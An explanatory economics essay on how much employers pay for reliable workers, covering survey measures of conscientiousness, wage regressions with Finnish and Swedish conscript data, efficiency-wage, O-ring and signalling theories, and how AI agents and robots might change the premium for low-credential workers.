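# The Economic Value of Human Reliability When Machines Follow Instructions Dependably

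## What is reliability at work, and how is its price measured?

Reliability, or dependability, at work means turning up, arriving on time, following instructions and keeping at a task when nobody is watching. Many jobs open to low-credential workers (workers without a university degree) consist of tasks that a new hire can learn within days, so employers care a good deal about which applicants will come in and do them. Economists place reliability among the noncognitive skills, which are personal traits and habits that affect work but that tests of reasoning or knowledge do not measure. The OECD's *Skills that Matter for Success and Well‑being in Adulthood* lists soft skills, character skills and employability skills as other names for noncognitive skills.

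AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, now do some of the work that employers used to give to dependable people, and robots do some of the physical work. If a machine can match a dependable person's habits, will employers still pay for those habits? This question assumes that machines follow instructions dependably, which also needs testing, because a machine that completes a task once may fail at the next attempt.

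### Four habits in one job

For a hotel room cleaner with fourteen rooms to finish before guests arrive at three, reliability includes attendance and punctuality. If she stays at home or comes in at ten, her colleagues have to clean her rooms or the guests wait. Reliability also includes following instructions, such as washing the drinking glasses in the kitchen instead of rinsing them at the bathroom basin. Guests can't see the difference, so the hotel depends on her to follow the rule. Persistence means cleaning the fourteenth room as thoroughly as the first. Honesty when unwatched means leaving the cash on the bedside table and not ticking off a room she never entered.

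A person can have some of these habits without the others. A cleaner who is never late may still steal, for example. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists several of the habits separately. O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Work Styles* defines dependability as being "reliable, responsible, and consistent in meeting work-related obligations", which includes attendance and following instructions. It puts honesty under integrity and persistence under perseverance.

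The database also has ratings of how much each habit helps in each occupation. Putka, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Hybrid Artificial Intelligence-Expert Method to Develop Work Style Ratings*, scored 891 occupations on 21 work styles, on a scale from −3 (very harmful to job performance) to +3 (very beneficial). Dependability had the highest average, 2.44, and its lowest score in any occupation was 0.95. The gap between dependability and achievement orientation, the habit of setting oneself hard goals, is widest in the occupations that need the least preparation, where they average 2.12 and 0.68. In those that need the most preparation, the averages are 2.51 and 2.03.

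Three large language models (AI systems that produce text) generated these scores, though the researchers then calibrated them against human experts' ratings of 125 occupations. The scores also measure usefulness rather than price. Even if every job needs a habit, an employer need not pay extra for it when nearly every applicant has it.

### How researchers observe it

Most of the evidence comes from personality questionnaires. Psychologists commonly describe personality with five broad traits: agreeableness (concern for others and willingness to cooperate), conscientiousness (being organised, responsible and hard-working), emotional stability, extraversion (energy and sociability) and openness to experience. Conscientiousness is the usual survey measure closest to reliability, but it is broad, so psychologists split it into narrower facets. A common list of six comes from the 1991 paper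 *Facet scales for agreeableness and conscientiousness*: competence, order, dutifulness, achievement striving, self-discipline and deliberation. Newer questionnaires often use three: organisation, productiveness and responsibility. *New wine in an old bottle* defines responsibility as commitment to fulfilling duties and obligations. For the OECD survey, interviewers in 29 countries and economies asked adults to rate, on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, statements such as "I am reliable, can always be counted on".

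Dutifulness is much closer to the cleaner's four habits than achievement striving is. The Finnish Defence Forces test conscripts on both traits, and *Evolving Returns to Personality* (Izadi and Tuhkuri, 2024) links the results to tax records for nearly half a million men. A conscript who agrees that "You can bend the law as long as you don't break it" loses points for dutifulness, while one who agrees that "I would like to achieve something really significant" gains points for achievement striving. Many excellent cleaners would disagree with both statements, and so would score better on dutifulness than on achievement striving.

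The data support the distinction. In an earlier analysis of the same test, Izadi and Tuhkuri found that dutifulness clustered with deliberation, the preference for planning ahead, while achievement striving clustered with sociability, energy, confidence and the wish to lead. Achievement striving also predicted schooling more strongly. Among men alike on the other measured traits, scoring one standard deviation (explained below) higher on achievement striving went with 0.65 more years of education, against 0.29 for dutifulness. So much of the link between conscientiousness and education seems to reflect ambition.

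Occupations show a similar pattern. Putka, Liu and Lewis (2025), in *Updating Higher-order Work Style Dimensions in the O*NET Work Styles Taxonomy*, found that jobs that reward dependability also tend to reward cautiousness, attention to detail and integrity, whereas jobs that reward achievement orientation tend to reward innovation and intellectual curiosity. They warn against assuming that a pattern across occupations also holds across people, so the Finnish result matters more here.

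Studies of the earnings return to conscientiousness usually combine obedience to rules with the drive to get ahead. When Izadi and Tuhkuri rebuilt their measure from dutifulness and deliberation alone, the estimated return fell. Even their dutifulness scale measures more than obedience to rules, because conscripts also score higher on it if they say they hold themselves and others to high standards.

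People flatter themselves when they describe their own character, especially with an interviewer in the room. Questionnaires also vary a lot in how thoroughly they measure a trait. The Finnish test has 18 statements on dutifulness, while the free questionnaire in *The IPIP-NEO-60*, by Maples, Williamson and colleagues, has two. Fewer statements generally mean more random error, and random error in measuring a trait pulls its estimated effect on pay towards zero.

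Olaru, Burrus and colleagues (2019), in *Situational Judgment Tests as a method for measuring personality*, tested two alternatives alongside ordinary self-description, with 546 American adults. One was a checklist of past behaviour, such as taking more than a day to return a phone call. The other was a set of 18 workplace dilemmas. In one, a supervisor wants a critical report by the end of the day, but following all the prescribed steps would make it late. Respondents rated how likely they were to take each of five courses of action, and the researchers compared their answers with those of four psychologists. Scores on the dilemmas rose with self-rated dependability, but a large part of the variation was not explained by personality. The scores seem to reflect knowledge of what a dependable worker would do, which a shrewd but unreliable applicant may also have.

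Employers can also use supervisors' ratings and absence records. On Chicago State University's rating form, *Dependability/Reliability*, the entry level covers coming to work on time as scheduled, being cooperative and available for assignments, and keeping a good attendance record. Supervisors know the person, but they can only rate what they see. Absence records from payrolls and time clocks don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they don't separate careless workers from those who were ill or whose bus broke down. Researchers also count words such as "reliable" or "punctual" in job advertisements. These counts are evidence of what employers want, but not of whether the person hired had the quality or what he or she earned for it.

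### Putting a price on a trait

No employer posts a price list for punctuality, so economists infer the price from differences in pay. Their tool is the wage regression, a statistical procedure that estimates how much pay differs, on average, between people who differ in one characteristic and are alike in the others that the researcher includes. In its simplest form:

ln(earnings) = a + b × conscientiousness + c × cognitive skills + error

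Here ln is the natural logarithm, the numbers a, b and c are estimated, and the error term is everything about a person's pay that the equation leaves out. The price of conscientiousness is b.

Researchers express the trait in standard deviations (SD), and a person one SD above average scores higher than about five-sixths of people. Because the left-hand side is a logarithm, b measures proportional differences in pay. Economists multiply b by 100 and call the result log points. A b of 0.05 is 5 log points per SD, which means that someone one SD higher on the trait earns about 5% more. If the average worker earns €2,000 a month, a person one SD above average earns roughly €2,100. Log points and percentages are nearly the same for small numbers but differ for large ones, and 50 log points is about 65%.

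Izadi and Tuhkuri's estimates show how much the estimated price of reliability depends on which variables the equation includes. The army tested the men at about age 20, and the earnings data cover ages 36 to 39, so those earnings cannot have influenced the test answers. Every version of the equation includes extraversion.

| Also held equal | Extra pay per SD of conscientiousness |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 10.3 log points |
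| Cognitive skills | 5.4 log points |
| Cognitive skills and years of education | 0.2 log points |

The drop from 10.3 to 5.4 occurs because conscientious men also did better on the army's reasoning tests, so the larger figure includes pay that goes with reasoning ability. The fall to 0.2, effectively zero, is harder to interpret. Conscientious men stay in education longer, and education goes with higher pay, so comparing only men with equal schooling removes from b any pay that conscientiousness brought them through a diploma.

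Controlling for schooling can hide some of what reliability earns, because schooling is partly a result of the trait. The estimate therefore can't establish that reliability pays only through qualifications, or that a dutiful cleaner without a degree earns no more than a careless one. Picture two men who left education with the same vocational certificate, one highly conscientious and one not. Given his personality, we would expect the conscientious man to have gone further. Something stopped him, perhaps illness or a family that needed his wages, and it may still be holding down his pay. If so, comparing the two men hides what his conscientiousness earns him. Economists call a variable like schooling a bad control, and Izadi and Tuhkuri give this warning about education, occupation and employer.

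The 5.4 figure does not fit the cleaner either, because it includes the rewards of degrees she does not have. Studying only low-credential workers does not solve the problem, because selecting people by their schooling also holds schooling equal. All of these figures are correlations between pay and personality, not experimental results, and they cover only Finnish men of one generation.

### Pay, premium and employment

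People who ask whether reliability "pays" can easily confuse three quantities. The level of pay is what a worker earns. The reliability premium, which b is meant to estimate, is the extra pay a more reliable worker earns over a less reliable one who is otherwise alike. The employment margin is the effect of reliability on whether a person has a job.

Suppose a town's hotels employ two kinds of cleaner, and cleaning machines become available. The numbers below are invented, and each of the lower rows shows a different possible outcome.

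| | Hourly pay, reliable | Hourly pay, less reliable | Premium | In work, reliable | In work, less reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | €13.00 | €12.00 | 8% | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| All cleaners' pay falls | €9.75 | €9.00 | 8% | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| The gap closes | €12.00 | €12.00 | none | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Hotels hire fewer people | €13.00 | €12.00 | 8% | 85 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

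If all pay falls by a quarter, the reliable cleaner is much worse off, although her premium has not changed. If the gap closes, she loses her premium, which was worth one euro an hour. In the last row, a wage regression would show no change, although half of the less reliable cleaners who had jobs have lost them. Machines could have several of these effects at once, or others, such as raising the pay of people who look after the machines.

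The employment margin is especially important in low-paid work, because a hotel that cannot pay a less reliable cleaner below the minimum wage may not hire her at all. Izadi and Tuhkuri measured this margin by counting a man as in work if he had a job at the end of the year and had earned more than about €8,100 during it. By that definition 84% were in work, and each SD of conscientiousness added 1.5 percentage points. This figure also shrinks to almost nothing once the equation includes education, but the bad-control warning applies again.

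Job losses can also distort the measured wage premium for reliability. A regression on the logarithm of earnings has to leave out people who earned nothing (7.4% of the yearly observations in the Finnish case). If hotels respond to machines by dismissing their least reliable cleaners, those workers disappear from the wage data, and the remaining cleaners are more alike in reliability. The measured premium can then shrink even though reliability now determines who keeps a job.

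## Why would an employer pay more for a dependable worker?

A hotel has a reason to pay a dependable cleaner more than a careless one if she is worth more to it and other hotels would otherwise hire her away. Economists have described four ways dependability can be worth money to an employer. All four can operate in the same job, but a machine would have to do something different to weaken each one.

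### More finished work for the same wages

The simplest explanation is that employers pay for dependability as they do for any other productive ability. *Incentive-Enhancing Preferences* (Bowles, Gintis and Osborne, 2001) summarises the standard theory of human capital, in which each of a worker's capabilities has a market price and the wage is their combined price.

Suppose two cleaners each have fourteen rooms to clean in a shift, and one leaves two rooms in a state no guest would accept. (The hotel figures here and below are invented.) If the hotel values a clean room at €8, the dependable cleaner's shift is worth €112 and her colleague's €96. Hotels competing for staff would bid up the dependable cleaner's pay until she earned about €16 more per shift, a premium of 17%.

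This explanation works better for care and persistence than for attendance. If an hourly-paid hotel cleaner without sick pay stays at home, the hotel saves her wages for the day. She earns less over the year, but her value per paid hour falls only if her absence disrupts other people's work. There is at least evidence that personality traits in general are related to job performance. *Employers’ Demand for Personality Traits* (Brenčič and McGee, 2023) cites several meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) that find this link.

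If a robot could clean a room for €5, no hotel would pay a person more than that per room, so the two shifts would be worth €70 and €60. Both cleaners would earn much less, and the gap between them would shrink from €16 to €10, but the dependable one would still earn 17% more. A minimum wage between €60 and €70 a shift would put the careless cleaner out of work without affecting the other. A machine would lower the percentage premium only if it brought the careless cleaner's output closer to her colleague's, for instance by photographing each room and pointing out the unwashed glasses before she leaves it.

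### Work that nobody has to watch

A hotel can buy eight hours of a cleaner's time, but it can't easily enforce a contract about how hard she scrubs. In the model Bowles and colleagues built around this problem, the employer sets a wage and the worker then decides how hard to work. The employer notices poor effort only some of the time and dismisses anyone it catches, so working harder lowers the chance of dismissal.

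The threat only matters if the job is better than whatever she would have without it. Economists call that difference the job rent. In the model, she raises her effort up to the point where

cost to her of a little more effort = job rent × the resulting fall in her chance of dismissal

Bowles and colleagues call a trait "incentive-enhancing" if a person who has it works harder at every wage. Patience is one such trait, because people who care about next year value keeping the job more. Another is the belief that one's actions matter, since a worker who thinks the boss will keep or fire her regardless has little reason to try. A third is shame at being out of work, which makes losing the job worse. These traits don't make anyone better at a task such as cleaning a bath, but an employer gets more effort for the same wage from workers who have them.

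The model predicts higher pay for a dependable worker only if employers can identify her and have to compete for her. If they could identify dependable workers and hire them at the same cost as others, nobody would hire the others. If no employer can tell who is dependable, none can pay extra for it. If only her present employer knows, it can keep most of the gain from her dependability.

Brenčič and McGee doubt that employers can see the trait so easily. Assessing personality takes tests or interviews, which cost more than reading a CV, and applicants have good reason to misrepresent themselves. They also find that studies of wages have given the model little support. They use job advertisements to test a variant in which the trait affects how workers are paid instead of how much.

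Bowles and colleagues' evidence comes from Osborne's earlier work on American and British survey data. Among American women with the same schooling, IQ, experience, number of children and family background, one standard deviation more fatalism went with 6.7% lower wages. In the British data, one standard deviation more aggression observed at age 11 went with 14.5% higher adult pay for men whose background predicted a high-status job, and 9% lower pay for men whose background predicted a low-status job. Neither fatalism nor aggression is the same as unreliability, so these figures don't measure how much employers pay for dependability. They do suggest that the same trait can raise a man's pay in a high-status job and lower it in a low-status one.

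Employers can also buy effort from people who have no such traits. An efficiency wage is pay above the market rate that a firm offers because it gets better work in return. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, explain how this works when firms cannot fully observe effort. If a cleaner can get an identical job the day after she is fired, she has little reason to work hard, so a hotel raises her wage to give her something to lose. When other hotels do the same, her pay is no longer higher than she could get elsewhere, but the hotels all hire fewer people at the higher wage. This creates unemployment, and the prospect of a long search for work now gives her a reason to work hard. Unemployed people would accept less, but they can't credibly promise to work hard at the lower wage.

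The lowest wage that prevents shirking is

unemployment benefit + cost of effort + cost of effort × (finding rate + ending rate + interest rate) ÷ detection rate

The finding rate is how quickly unemployed people get work, the ending rate is how often jobs end for reasons other than shirking, and the detection rate is how quickly the firm catches a shirker. Suppose the benefit is worth €6 an hour, the effort of working properly is equivalent to losing €2 an hour, and the three rates in brackets add up to 1.25 a year. If the hotel takes a year on average to catch a shirker, the detection rate is 1 and it has to pay €6 + €2 + €2.50, or €10.50 an hour. If it takes about ten weeks, the detection rate is 5 and €8.50 is enough.

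Every worker in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model is identical, so everyone who holds the job gets the same extra pay. That extra pay is part of the general level of pay, not a reliability premium.

Suppose working properly costs one cleaner only €1 an hour, because she would feel bad about leaving a room dirty. At the slower detection rate, €8.25 is enough to keep her working properly. Because she is cheaper to motivate, a hotel with no competitors might pay her less than her colleagues. Competition can raise her pay, but not above €10.50 if she only does the same work as a colleague on that wage. Her advantage would then be a better chance of getting the job. She can earn more than the others only if she does more at the same wage, as in Bowles and colleagues' model, or if she saves the hotel money in another way. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that firms can use stricter monitoring in place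 of higher wages, but monitoring also costs money. If supervision costs €1 an hour for each ordinary cleaner, one who needs none could be worth €11.50.

A machine that can't clean can therefore still reduce the value of her conscience. Software that catches skipped rooms within weeks would cut the pay that ordinary cleaners need from €10.50 to €8.50, and the pay she needs from €8.25 to €7.25. Her advantage would fall from €2.25 to €1.25, and cheaper supervision would reduce it further. In the model, firms would also hire more people at the lower wage.

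### One missing person can stop the whole crew

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, begins with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, failed in the cold. He argues that much ordinary work is similar, because a mistake in one task can ruin the value of all the others. He defines a worker's skill as the expected share of the product's value that survives when that worker does the task. In the simplest case, this is the chance that the worker gets it right. The value of the product is then proportional to all the workers' chances multiplied together.

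Attendance is a good example. A shift that needs four people might be worth $1,000 if all four come and nothing if anyone is missing.

| Each person's chance of turning up | Chance of a full crew | Expected value of the shift | Value per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 81% | $815 | $204 |
| 0.99 | 96% | $961 | $240 |

In Kremer's model, workers of equal reliability end up in the same crews, and if the business uses no capital, each worker's pay equals the figure in the last column. A person who turns up 4% more often earns 18% more, whereas under the first explanation, 4% more output would bring only 4% more pay. The pay gap grows with the number of people who must be present, and in a crew of ten it would be about 51%.

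The crews would sort themselves because a reliable worker adds more to a reliable crew. Replacing a worker whose chance is 0.95 with one at 0.99 adds about $39 a shift if the other three are at 0.99, and about $34 if they are at 0.95, so the reliable crew's employer outbids the other. The incentive is weak in a crew this small, though. Two sorted crews together produce only about $6 a shift more than two mixed crews with two workers of each kind, a difference an employer could easily overlook.

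Machines that need people to run them can raise the premium for reliability, because when absences keep a crew from working, the employer also wastes the rent on the machines. In Kremer's equations, if capital receives a third of revenue, the same difference in attendance brings 28% more pay. Kremer adds that these production processes give employers more reason to pay efficiency wages, since shirking does more damage.

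Kremer cites evidence that janitors and secretaries earn more in high-paying industries than in low-paying ones. This fits his theory, which implies that employers in high-paying industries choose more careful people for every post. He accepts that other explanations are possible, such as pressure for fairness inside firms. Shapiro and Stiglitz's theory also predicts higher pay wherever mistakes are expensive, even if the janitors are all alike, so this pattern can't show which theory is right.

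The weakest assumption in the crew example is that nobody can stand in for an absent worker. In Kremer's model, two mediocre workers can't replace one good one, but many employers arrange roughly that by keeping somebody on call. With a fifth person at 0.95 ready to fill in, the chance of a full crew rises from 81% to 98%. Raising one worker's reliability from 0.95 to 0.99 then adds only about $7 a shift, compared with $34 without the backup.

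The same arithmetic applies to machines. A robot that always works and can fill in for any one person at short notice would cut the $34 to about $5. But if three such robots permanently replaced three colleagues, the remaining person's improvement would be worth $40, a result that later models of automation develop. This part of the premium falls only if a machine can quickly cover for the person, while reliable machines that work alongside the person raise it.

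### Evidence of a habit that employers cannot see in advance

Employers usually don't know who is dependable, although the discussion so far has assumed they do. Kremer also considers a version in which firms see only an imperfect test of each worker. If half of the variation in test scores is noise, a crew member who scores 0.99 earns only about 9% more than one who scores 0.95, compared with 18% more under a perfect test. The rest of each worker's pay depends on how good workers are on average.

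Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket. The employer can't observe what an applicant will produce and has to go by things such as education, previous work and criminal record. Applicants can change some of these, which Spence calls signals. Employers can only use a signal to tell good workers from bad ones if it costs the good workers less, counting time and unpleasantness as costs. If it cost everyone the same, all applicants would face the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

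His example has two groups of workers, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. Suppose the second group is the dependable one. Schooling costs them half as much per unit, perhaps because handing in work on time comes easily to them, and in the simplest reading schooling does not make anyone more productive. Suppose also that employers pay 2 to anybody with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everybody else. An undependable person who got 1.5 units would earn 2 and bear a cost of 1.5, leaving 0.5, so she does better to get no schooling and earn 1. A dependable person would bear a cost of 0.75 and keep 1.25, so she does better to get the schooling. Since only dependable people get it, employers find that their rule was right. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the groups equally well.

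Nobody gains much from this arrangement. If half the workers were dependable and schooling didn't exist, employers would pay everyone the average, 1.5, which even dependable workers would prefer to 1.25.

A good reference from a former employer works on the same principle, because getting one takes little extra effort for people who come to work every day anyway and a great deal for people who don't. For a cleaner without a diploma, a reference may be the best available evidence of dependability, although Shapiro and Stiglitz suspect that employers use work histories less when they hire for the lowest-paid jobs.

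Caplan (2018) makes the strongest claims for signalling in *The Case against Education*. He argues that education serves mainly to certify intelligence, work ethic and conformity, and only secondarily to build skill. In a 2010 debate on Econlib, an economics website, Caplan wrote that employers can judge intelligence fairly easily, but conscientiousness and conformity are hard to spot and applicants have every reason to fake them. He argues that this is also why the proof takes years. In an earlier Econlib post (2006), he wrote that "a lazy weirdo" can seem hard-working for a few months, so an employer who wants the most conscientious tenth of people needs a hurdle at which nearly everyone else gives up.

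One piece of evidence is that Americans who leave high school early and later pass the General Equivalency Diploma, a set of tests meant to show the same knowledge, earn less than people who finished school. A Cato Institute review of Caplan's book quotes his view of what employers learn from the certificate: "I have the brains but not the grit to finish high school." The review also describes a sharp rise in income at graduation, which is hard to explain if each year of lessons just adds more skill. But dropouts may differ from graduates in other ways too, such as health or family trouble, so grit may not explain the whole pay gap.

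Caplan's critics think he has the proportions of skill and signaling wrong. McPherson, who reviewed the book for *Education Next*, agrees that credentials signal qualities to employers, but objects that Caplan defines skill too narrowly. The economist Bill Dickens, who debated Caplan in 2010, thinks people mainly learn work habits in high school and college, so a diploma would indicate reliability because school had produced some of it. He argued that schools, because they are teaching, forgive mistakes that an employer would not. He also pointed to complaints from businesses in countries with weaker school systems that their workers lack discipline.

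Caplan answered that those countries have many other problems. In a post for Econlib (2011), he added that few jobs would tolerate a 50% attendance rate or twelve hours of work a week. This is a good reply about universities, and Caplan aims it especially at college, but it is weaker for the schools that low-credential workers attended, where attendance is taken every morning. His estimate that signalling accounts for about 80% of what education adds to earnings doesn't settle the matter, since he gives it a margin of ten points and Dickens rejects it. The Finnish finding that the premium for conscientiousness disappears among men with equal schooling doesn't settle it either, because we would expect that result both if diplomas certify the trait and if conscientious people simply learn more at school.

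*Contra Caplan on higher education*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a student could demonstrate intelligence and conscientiousness to employers for far less than the price of a degree. For intelligence it proposes test scores, which don't show whether someone will come to work reliably. Dickens suggested that firms could start people on very low wages while they prove themselves. Caplan objects that any easier route attracts people who want to avoid the hard one, so employers would distrust whoever took it.

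A machine could upset this arrangement in two ways. If it did lazy students' coursework, a diploma would become about as easy for them to earn as for dependable students, and Spence's condition would fail. Employers would then pay both groups the same average wage, even though they valued dependability as much as before. If instead a machine kept a trustworthy record of who turns up and finishes the job, employers would rely less on diplomas as proof of dependability. The extra pay for a diploma could fall while the extra pay for reliability rose, because employers could identify dependable people and compete for them. Dependable workers without diplomas, such as a cleaner who never finished school, would gain the most.

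## How large is the premium, and which workers earn it?

Someone who is one standard deviation more conscientious than otherwise similar people earns roughly 2% more, which is about €40 on a monthly wage of €2,000. Estimates run from zero to about 5%. Finnish data suggest that conscientious people earn more mainly by getting into better-paid occupations, so a conscientious cleaner who stays in that job would gain little. For people with few qualifications, conscientiousness seems to affect whether they have work more than how much they earn.

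### What the pooled studies find

More conscientious workers tend to earn more, but most individual studies can't distinguish this link from chance. *The Big Five Personality Traits and Earnings* (Alderotti, Rapallini and Traverso, 2022) collected 63 articles from 2001 to 2020. Of their 90 main estimates for conscientiousness, about 31% were positive and statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. About 3% were negative and significant, and the other two-thirds were too imprecise to rule out zero. This count is misleading because a small study can easily miss a small effect. The paper's combined average, which gives more weight to precise estimates, was clearly positive.

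That average was 0.025. It is a partial correlation, which measures on a scale from −1 to 1 how closely two things move together among people who are otherwise alike, so it doesn't mean 2.5% more pay. Its square, 0.06%, is the share of the remaining variation in pay that is associated with conscientiousness. Converting the correlation to money requires knowing how much pay varies among otherwise similar workers. If the standard deviation (SD) is 50 log points (an assumed figure), one SD more conscientiousness goes with 0.025 × 50, or about 1.3% more pay.

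*The relationship between the Big Five personality traits and earnings* (Vella, 2024) avoided the conversion by including only studies that explain the logarithm of earnings. Its pooled premium for conscientiousness was 1.6% per SD, based on 231 estimates from 52 studies. A World Bank paper, *Do Socio-Emotional Skills Pay Off and Can They Be Developed Through Training?* (Angel-Urdinola, Kugler and colleagues, 2026), found wage gains of 1.4% to 3.1% per SD across the five broad traits. The 3.1% is for low agreeableness, so the gain for conscientiousness is smaller. The three syntheses share some of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

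Published studies may also overstate the premium, because journals tend to prefer papers that find an effect, and an imprecise estimate has to be large to be statistically significant. If small studies report systematically larger effects than big ones, some small studies with weak results are probably missing from the literature. Vella found this pattern for conscientiousness, and correcting for it reduced the premium to 0.6%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Vella warns against concluding that personality is irrelevant to pay, because several influences may be cancelling each other out.

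Alderotti and colleagues looked for the same bias and found little. Adding the studies that seemed to be missing lowered their average only from 0.025 to 0.023. They took one preferred estimate from each sample, whereas Vella took every reported estimate, up to 120 from a single paper. Vella's correction also assumes that only luck and selective reporting make the results of small and large studies differ. If small studies used longer questionnaires, they would find larger effects because they measured the trait better. Large national surveys do rely on short questionnaires, but Alderotti and colleagues found no sign that the number of questions changed the result for conscientiousness. The 0.6% is therefore a serious possibility, but less certain than the 1.6% it corrects.

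In both syntheses, results also varied between studies far more than sampling error would explain. Some of the variation is geographical. Alderotti and colleagues found a partial correlation of about 0.014 in most countries and about 0.036 in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They suggest that more competitive labour markets reward individual effort more. Vella found a larger premium among people under 35 than among older workers. If employers learn only gradually who is dependable, the premium should instead grow as workers build up a record.

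### One survey in many countries

The OECD's *How are social and emotional skills rewarded in work and life?* uses a single 2023 survey that put the same questions to adults in each country and tested their literacy, whereas pooled studies combine different questionnaires and equations. Among employed people aged 25 to 65, those one standard deviation higher in conscientiousness earned 1.9% more per hour on average across OECD countries, and those one standard deviation higher in literacy earned 9% more. On a wage of €2,000 a month, those gaps are €38 and €180. Both estimates control for years of education, the other Big Five traits, age, gender, parents' education and family circumstances.

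A worker at the threshold of the most conscientious sixth is two standard deviations more conscientious than one at the threshold of the least conscientious sixth, and earns about 4% more. Employers seem to pay more for other traits. A one-standard-deviation increase in emotional stability went with 2.8% higher wages, and the same increase in extraversion with 2.6%. Conscientiousness had a positive link to wages in only 10 countries, and in Poland, where the OECD advises caution with the data, the link was negative. All five traits together accounted for 1.4% of the differences in wages, against 4.1% for literacy.

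These averages include both professors and cleaners, and they come from a single year. Finnish data track the premium over fifteen years and show where in the earnings distribution it changed.

### Half a million Finnish men

Izadi and Tuhkuri, whose conscript data showed how much the estimate depends on schooling, also tracked the return to each trait from 2001 to 2015. They compared men of the same ages in each year, so age could not explain the trend. The army gave every cohort the same personality test, so the scores are comparable across years.

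The return to conscientiousness stayed at about 5 log points per standard deviation throughout, while the return to cognitive skills fell and the return to extraversion tripled. When the researchers also controlled for years of education, the return to conscientiousness stayed at zero and the return to extraversion rose from 5 to 9 log points.

An average can hide what happens to low earners, so Izadi and Tuhkuri also estimated returns at different points in the earnings distribution. A fifth of the men in a group earn less than its 20th percentile. The return at the 20th percentile is the difference in that earnings level between a more conscientious group and an otherwise similar but less conscientious one. The table gives extra annual earnings per SD, in log points.

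| | All men, 2001 | All men, 2015 | 20th percentile, 2001 | 20th percentile, 2015 | Median, 2001 | Median, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive skills | 18 | 13 | 19 | 13 | 14 | 11 |
| Extraversion | 2.5 | 7.5 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Conscientiousness | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

In 2001 conscientiousness carried a larger premium among low-earning men than among middle earners, but by 2015 that difference had gone. For low earners, the premium for conscientiousness fell from seven log points to about five, while the premium for being sociable and energetic rose by five. Between 2001 and 2015, earnings rose by 33% for men in the bottom third for cognitive skills and the top third for extraversion, compared with 19% for men in the bottom third for both.

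This is the closest the Finnish data come to showing a fall in the price of reliability for low-paid workers. It happened before AI agents existed, and Izadi and Tuhkuri are uncertain what caused the wider pattern. They think rising demand for teamwork probably explains part of it, and mention a decline in the value of obedience as another possibility. The average trends were the same when they measured conscientiousness by dutifulness and deliberation alone. Some of the low earners in these data are men with degrees.

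The premium for conscientiousness came mostly from occupation. A man one standard deviation more conscientious worked, on average, in an occupation that paid €2,761 more a year, about 6% of the average income in the sample. For extraversion, the difference was only €431. Conscientious men were more likely to be professionals, managers or office workers, and less likely to work in production, services or sales. Among men in the same occupation, the extra pay for conscientiousness was close to zero. Extraverted men earned 2.9 log points more than colleagues with the same education and occupation at the same firm.

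Within broad groups of occupations, the return to conscientiousness was larger in higher-status work and smallest in services, sales and production, which include most jobs for low-credential workers. The earlier warning about schooling also applies to occupation, so the true return within these jobs could be higher than the estimate, but the data contain no evidence that it is large.

### Why Swedish results look better for noncognitive skills

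Swedish studies of conscripts appear to contradict the flat Finnish trend. In *The Rising Return to Noncognitive Skill* (2022), Edin and colleagues found that the wage return to noncognitive skills rose through the 1990s and 2000s, while the return to cognitive skills declined after about 2000. This would suggest a growing wage premium for dependable workers if "noncognitive skills" meant "reliability".

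The Swedish army assessed fitness for service rather than reliability. A psychologist interviewed each conscript and gave him an overall score from 1 to 9, with separate scores for social maturity, psychological energy, intensity and emotional stability. Psychological energy comes closest to reliability because it includes perseverance. *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability* (Lindqvist and Vestman, 2011) describes interviewers who looked for initiative, independence, an outgoing character and a willingness to take responsibility. These qualities suit a sergeant or a team leader, but a quiet cleaner who never misses a shift and never takes charge might score rather low.

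The Finnish army scored the traits separately, which allows a check. When Izadi and Tuhkuri averaged seven of them into one broad measure like the Swedish one, the return to that measure also rose, from 7.5 to 11 log points. Extraversion accounted for the whole increase. The Swedish rise probably has a similar source, although this can't be proved from the Swedish scores.

Lindqvist and Vestman also report a result more relevant to low-credential workers. Men who were unemployed or had low annual earnings mostly lacked noncognitive rather than cognitive ability, whereas cognitive ability better predicted wages among skilled workers. Izadi and Tuhkuri also found larger returns to noncognitive skills among low earners, but Edin and colleagues found larger returns near the top of the earnings distribution.

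The studies may conflict partly because they measure pay differently. Annual earnings depend on how many months a person worked, and many low earners work only part of the year. A trait that helps someone stay in work will therefore raise annual earnings most among low earners, even if it has no effect on hourly pay. Vella cites Collischon (2020), which used wages and found a stronger link with conscientiousness among the highly paid.

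### Workers without a degree

The best-known American evidence on low-credential workers concerns the GED, the high-school equivalency certificate. In *The Importance of Noncognitive Skills*, Heckman and Rubinstein (2001) compared GED holders with other high-school dropouts. GED holders did about as well on tests of reasoning and knowledge as graduates who never went to college, and they earned more than other dropouts. But among people with equal test scores, GED holders earned less than dropouts without the certificate.

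Heckman and Rubinstein inferred that GED holders lacked something the tests did not measure. This fits the GED holders' records of getting into more trouble as teenagers and changing jobs more often.

The study shows that ability on paper is worth little to people who lack some other quality. It doesn't isolate which quality, though it is often cited as proof that reliability pays. Heckman and Rubinstein found and named a gap in pay but didn't measure punctuality or persistence at work, so health or family trouble could again be part of the explanation. A direct measure of dependability would be better, and a study from the 1970s had one.

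Edwards (1976), in *Individual Traits and Organizational Incentives*, asked workers at private and public employers in the Boston area to rate their colleagues on a list of traits, then compared these ratings with supervisors' judgements of the same people. Three clusters of traits predicted a good judgement from supervisors, but their importance depended on rank. In the lowest jobs, supervisors most valued following rules. In the middle ranks, they most valued dependability, which Edwards used to mean steady, predictable work without close supervision. Near the top, they favoured people who had adopted the firm's goals.

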